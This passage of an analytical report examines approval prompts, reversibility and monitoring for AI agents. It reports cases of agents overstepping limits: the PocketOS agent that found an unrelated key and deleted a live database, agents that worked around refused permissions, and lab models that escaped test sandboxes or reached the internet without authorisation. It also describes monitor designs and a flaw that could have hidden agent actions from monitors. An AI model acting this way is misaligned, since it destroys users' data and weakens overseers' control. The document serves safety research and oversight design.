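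The wording probably helped too, because participants could easily understand "Read your private messages" and compare it with the errands they had given the assistant. A shell command is much less clear, even to a programmer. The experiment can't show how much the wording mattered, because Yan used the same descriptions for every group.

Fatigue can explain only a little of the difference, since the coding testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

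The difference is more striking because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while some of the overreach was trivial. Of the people who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of overreach.

### How often an agent should pause

Prompts can also help users check whether an agent is doing the job properly. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and entering scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually saw the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. One complained that the agent had wasted time on something far from what they wanted, when an earlier question could have cleared up the misunderstanding.

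The participants didn't want to approve every step either. One said, "I'd rather do it myself." Six of the eight found that being able to take over at any moment didn't help much, because they still didn't know when to look.

When something had gone wrong, participants usually checked the result, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Zhou and colleagues built a model that estimates how long these activities take and places the pauses to minimize the expected total time.

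A simplified example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. A check takes 20 seconds, and correcting a mistake takes 30 seconds. The user finds every mistake. After each correction, the agent repeats all the steps it took after the mistake, and the user checks again.

| Check after every | Time spent checking | Time spent repeating steps | Total time for the task |
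|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 10.0 minutes | 0 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| 5 steps | 2.4 minutes | 1.0 minute | 14.2 minutes |
| 10 steps | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| 30 steps (only at the end) | 0.8 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The totals include 10 minutes for the steps themselves and 45 seconds for corrections. On average, the agent makes 1.5 mistakes in 30 steps. With a check after every *k* steps, each mistake spoils an average of (*k* − 1)/2 later steps, so the repeated work takes 15(*k* − 1) seconds. Checking less often shortens the total until the extra repeated work takes longer than the skipped checks would have. The interval matters little here, since pausing after every 5 steps or every 10 takes almost the same total time.

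Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people, who supervised agents in three kinds of task and corrected the agents' mistakes. Each person tried both the model's pauses and a single check at the end. The pauses reduced the time per task by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. This comparison shows that some checks along the way are better than none, but not whether the model's timing is better than a simple rule such as pausing after every ten steps.

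These pauses will also save less time as agents become more accurate. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of roughly 30% to 60% on long tasks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which newer ones have since replaced. If each step in the example had only a 1% chance of going wrong, checking about every 15 steps would be best, but would save only 25 seconds over a single check at the end.

Expected time is a good measure for work that an agent can redo, such as filling in a spreadsheet, but a poor one for actions it can't take back, such as a payment or a message to the wrong person. The user has to see these actions before they happen, even when a mistake is unlikely and the pause slows the task on average.

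## Why developers switch approvals off

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks off. Public reports of accidents and interviews with developers give some of the reasons, which usage figures can't show. Researchers have also built a system that, instead of asking for approval first, keeps an agent's changes reversible until the user has seen them.

### 290 reports of mishandled files

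"YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for settings that let an agent run every command without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from bug reports and discussions on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

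The 290 reports comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers read 100 of them to define categories of cause, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels. A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls contributed to 218, often because blocking one tool left the agent another way to do the same thing. An agent that can't use its built-in delete tool may still be able to run `rm` in the shell.

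User review was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had run with automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems. The researchers explain that some users accept the risk of automatic approval, or "YOLO mode", because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. Approving `python3 setup.py`, which usually installs a Python package, means approving whatever code the file contains. Similarly, `cargo build` compiles a Rust program but can also run scripts that come with the program's dependencies. Such a script could read the user's login key and change their shell settings, but the prompt would show only `cargo build`. Developers who find that the prompts reveal so little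 have less reason to keep them.

Other users switched protections off because they blocked legitimate work. Sandboxes stopped test suites and builds, and repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox led people to disable the sandbox altogether. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

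The study is better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often, because people write about disasters rather than uneventful sessions. The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. Comparing the two shares can't show whether switching the checks off adds risk, because the reports cover 13 products and include flaws that nobody had met in ordinary use.

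### How practitioners decide what to allow

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about what they understood of their agents' actions and how they answered permission requests. Half of the practitioners were in Sweden, and 12 used Claude Code. The researchers then turned the recurring answers into a survey. Of its 115 respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

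| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely if the access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to allow deletion | 69.2% |
| Less likely if the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow full administrator access | 56.1% |

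These practitioners mostly don't work out everything a command will do. They judge a request by its scope, its apparent risk, whether it fits the task and how familiar it looks. The shortcuts are sensible, but `python3 setup.py` could pass all four checks during an ordinary installation.

Nearly half the respondents (47.7%) said they read approval requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions altogether, felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, and a third interviewee often approved them without much thought in a rush to deliver something.

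Refusing requests can also seem pointless. One interviewee refused several from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set.

These answers led Salerno and colleagues to warn about repeated approvals, which can come from habit or deadline pressure as well as fatigue. Trust also plays a part, since 57.0% of respondents were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. A click on "allow" doesn't record which of these reasons led to it. If a developer approves everything in the week before a release, a product that learns from past answers could therefore keep granting the same permissions in quieter weeks, when the developer might have refused some of them.

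The participants were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and they described their own behaviour. People may overstate how carefully they read, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The survey is a better guide to what people pay attention to than to how closely they check it. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and one relied on backups and Git version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action.

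### A filesystem that holds changes back

Many users currently can't undo the damage. In 40% of the file reports with a known outcome, the user permanently lost some or all of the data. Another 29% describe a recovery that took substantial effort, and 31% describe an easy one. Git often can't help because it tracks only chosen files inside a project, and the agent can delete the folder that holds Git's history.

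The researchers who collected the reports built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that makes an agent's changes reversible. In the bug-fixing task, it would handle the install command like this:

1. The agent runs the command without an approval prompt. The command sees the computer's files as usual, but YoloFS puts every change in separate storage and leaves the originals alone.
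2. The package's script tries to read the user's login key. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user, naming the file and the operation. If no answer comes in time, it refuses.
3. When the command ends, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and which accesses failed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try a different package.
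4. At the end of the session, the user sees the overall changes and the permission decisions, then commits the changes to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

YoloFS applies permission rules to files and folders, whatever command tries to reach them. The user can allow all access, deny all access, allow only reading, or choose to be asked either about every access or only about writing. An answer to a prompt can become a rule for later sessions. By comparison, Codex in one case offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have allowed such edits to any file.

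YoloFS reverses changes to files only. It can't retrieve a message or undo a change to a database on another computer.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. Codex asked the user every time, but its prompts showed the command without its hidden effects. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight projects, but accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of these, an installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent judged this "safe and expected".

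Those three changes would have waited for the user's review, but no users took part in the test. An agent had already found the changes reasonable, and a tired person might too. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. After a long session, people might approve the final list without reading it, as they do with other approval screens.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

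| Agent | Tasks completed | Permission requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's approval requests, but Codex's sandbox did equally well without a new filesystem. The count leaves out the final review. If the user reviewed the result of every task, the YoloFS figure could rise to 1.4, which is more than Claude Code alone. YoloFS should still reduce the total in longer sessions, where one review covers many commands, but the test didn't include any long sessions.

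YoloFS adds little computing overhead. It read and wrote large files at speeds within 2% of those of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a realistic series of changes to the Linux kernel, it kept pace with Ext4 until the end, when committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. However, it runs only on Linux and requires kernel-level changes, which many companies would hesitate to make on employees' computers.

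### When undoing can replace asking

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring what an agent has changed: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a local file can meet all three, but many other actions can't.

| What the agent did | Best remedy | What the remedy can't repair | When the user should decide |
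|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a local file | Restore a copy saved beforehand | Little, if the user notices soon | Afterwards, in a review |
| Sent a message | Send a correction | What the recipient has read or done | Before it goes out |
| Leaked a password or key | Cancel it and issue a new one | Whatever a stranger has already taken | Before the agent reads it |
| Deleted a company's live database | Restore a separate backup | Newer entries and the interruption | Before the deletion |

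*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the user plainly that a sent email can't be undone and offering to send a follow-up message instead. *Parallax* (2026) proposes an agent design that saves the earlier state before destructive actions, but acknowledges that this can't reverse effects on outside systems and calls for human approval of irreversible actions. Backups can restore a database, but not always completely. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test version, and that backups recovered only part of the data.

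Even a local file becomes harder to restore once other people have worked on it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved the later edit if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undo therefore becomes less reliable the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

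Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that connect agents to other software. They rated 333 as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they judged 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model, about half of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

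If so few actions are restorable, asking for approval only for the others saves few prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, from AgentDojo and a test of conversational agents. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every write. The restorability rule triggered slightly more because it also treated some web visits as possible leaks. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one request.

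Those tests contain few edits to private files, whereas a coding agent makes them constantly. Undo could replace approval prompts in much of a coding agent's work inside a project, but in little of an office agent's work with email, payments and bookings. Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on the surrounding software. *L3M* (2026), an agent system that assigns each tool a limit on how far its effects can be undone, treats shell commands as irreversible even in a sandbox with no network. If the same command ran on YoloFS, the user could reverse its changes to files.

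### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an agent deleted his company's live data. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a key that would allow this until it found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, rental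 companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

The agent did not follow its written instructions. Crane says the project's settings contained explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed several that it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation after the event. One of the rules mentioned only destructive Git commands, whereas the agent had sent a request to a hosting company. But better wording might not have helped. @IT describes an earlier case where an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database, although the user had told it 11 times not to make changes.

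The missing control was a delay or confirmation at Railway. Writing for the company, Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours, while the programming interface the agent used carried them out at once. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave far too much access, covering everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower kind of key. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so the case doesn't show that an approval prompt failed or that someone had switched it off.

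Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those requested through the API, and also delays deleting backups. Abdelwahab adds that the company will review how users set a key's permissions.

Crane had asked for a stricter control, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would have stopped the deletion, but it would also hold up every legitimate script that removes old storage. Railway's delay lets those scripts run as before and gives the owner two days to reverse a mistake.

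The delay protects the data only if someone notices in time. Among the file reports that mention when users discovered the harm, users noticed immediately in 83% and later in 10%. In 8%, they were still unaware, mostly of stolen passwords or keys. A car rental company will soon notice missing reservations, but the owner of a rarely used archive might not look at it for weeks.

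## Restrictions on the laboratories' own agents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also use agents in their own research, so they lose working time themselves when they restrict those agents. During 2026 both companies stopped some of this work after their models overreached, then restarted it under closer monitoring. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which rarely quantify the lost time.

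### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, so researchers had good reason to keep using it. During limited use inside the company, it sometimes went past limits OpenAI had set, and the company paused internal access. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted, but by 20 July it had been restoring limited access for several weeks.

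OpenAI concluded that it was no longer enough to judge one action at a time, as approval prompts do. An agent that works for days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would have approved. The company therefore added a monitor before it restored access:

1. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is working around a user's limit or a safety boundary.
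2. If it finds such signs, it pauses the session and alerts the user.
3. The user inspects the record and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.

In the last step, the person who wants the task finished makes the decision. People may pay more attention to rare alarms than to routine prompts, but in Yan's experiment they approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that an automated reviewer had referred to them.

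OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. In one miss, the agent issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine. The low rating partly reflects luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

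### The August pauses at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI models in a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

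OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. An agent may use real tools in those attempts, so it can cause harm even during training.

The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. On 7 August, OpenAI gained a second reason for caution when it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

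OpenAI set stricter conditions for the restarted work. It required stronger sandboxes for programs that run model-written code, put more barriers between risky work and the internet, and began using its own models to attack these defences continuously. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring requirement covers every use with tools.

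Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

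Under this rule, the agent stops if a doubt is unresolved. The decision also involves people who didn't start the task, much as Mitchell and colleagues propose. But if both steps took their full time, the agent could keep running for an hour. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds, so the sandbox and network limits still have to prevent fast damage.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra had become more careful. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around Auto-review's refusals. These results are encouraging but cover only the situations that OpenAI thought to simulate.

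OpenAI warned that the new monitoring would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. If it pauses an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if it interrupts a task that a developer is running with Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

### Anthropic's halted tests and training

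*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) later reported that the company had paused some training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests in outside organisations' environments. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools in which a model trains.

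By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for an improved classifier.

The classifier used in evaluations checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than an alert that may take 30 minutes, but each false alarm ends the whole run. Anthropic doesn't report how often false alarms happen.

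Outside testers that use unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have more preparation to do. Anthropic asks them to:

- cut off internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation
- let the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins
- confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for another way when it can't
- state in the prompt what the model may and may not touch
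- monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

An evaluation that needs the internet requires a separate discussion with Anthropic about whether the tester can reliably detect and stop overreach.

Anthropic had already made a larger effort in the spring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in its security work, especially those run by third parties, where the July incidents occurred.

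Human reviewers also weakened the checks on training by sometimes dismissing automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Approval prompts have a similar problem, though there people review shell commands rather than environments. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay

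In September an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. In response, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use with tools for its most capable models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping work. It seems more likely that NDTV's date is a misprint for 20 September.

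The models did not regain all their earlier access. OpenAI now bars internet access while training its most advanced models. This removes a major route for harm but probably also makes it harder to train agents for work that depends on live websites.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and mistakes in how it had set up some services. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also says it found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult one.

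Anthropic announced another restriction on 30 November, this time without a preceding incident. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors.

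Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

### What the companies say it cost

| Restriction | Length | Cost the company described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not stated | Unnecessary interruptions after access resumed |
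| OpenAI's August training pauses | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | "great cost and delays", plus computing for monitoring |
| Anthropic's evaluations and training environments | Several weeks for training; not stated for evaluations | No figure for the summer pauses |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A competitive cost |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | At least six weeks | Lost time, and staff moved from work on capabilities |

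OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. If the same computers run both the models and the monitoring, about a sixth of their capacity goes to monitoring (20 ÷ 120). Unlike a two-week pause, this extra load lasts as long as the monitoring does.

Claims that restrictions put a company at a competitive disadvantage are harder to assess. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI described its September pause as such a disadvantage and called for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. The disadvantage is plausible, but both companies also benefit from appearing willing to make sacrifices. In August, Axios noted that both were preparing for expected stock market listings.

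Some of the lost time may also have been useful. The engineers who repaired broken training tasks at Anthropic were improving the next model as well as making it safer. A count of paused days would not account for that benefit, or for work that researchers postponed rather than abandoned.

### Whether the controls were too loose or the pauses too broad

These events may show that the controls were too loose for what the models could do, and OpenAI's own statements support this reading. Before August, its monitoring did not cover every training run or use with tools. The company also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, its own test agents ran with weaker safeguards than its customers' agents.

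Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence in evaluations that needed several. OpenAI found that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas the long-running model often kept trying. Sandbox settings that had been adequate for one generation of models were therefore inadequate for the next.

The opposing reading is that the companies had misconfigured some test environments and should have repaired those instead of stopping so much other work. Neither company says exactly this, but Anthropic came closest. It said its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a third party's environment. In February, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release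 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Misconfiguration was clearly a large part of the problem, including in OpenAI's September incident, but it can't explain everything. In one case that Anthropic reviewed, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. In its preliminary investigation, Anthropic also blames the models' behaviour, saying that they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

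Training in flawed environments may help to produce that behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public Claude models did. Real training contains a much smaller share of such environments, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It still gives a reason to pause training in a flawed environment until it is repaired, because a better sandbox alone would not prevent the effect.

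That argument supports a targeted pause like Anthropic's, which covered only higher-risk environments. OpenAI's September search is the best evidence for going further, because correcting only the setting that caused the incident would have left the other flaws in place. Finding those flaws required a broad search, but it is less clear that all training of the most capable models had to stop during it. Continuing the training would have saved up to 11 days but left those models running on systems with serious unknown weaknesses.

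Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that one of these weaknesses could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

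This finding supports the view that the controls were too loose. It is particularly serious because OpenAI had made monitoring a condition of restarting work. The company told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
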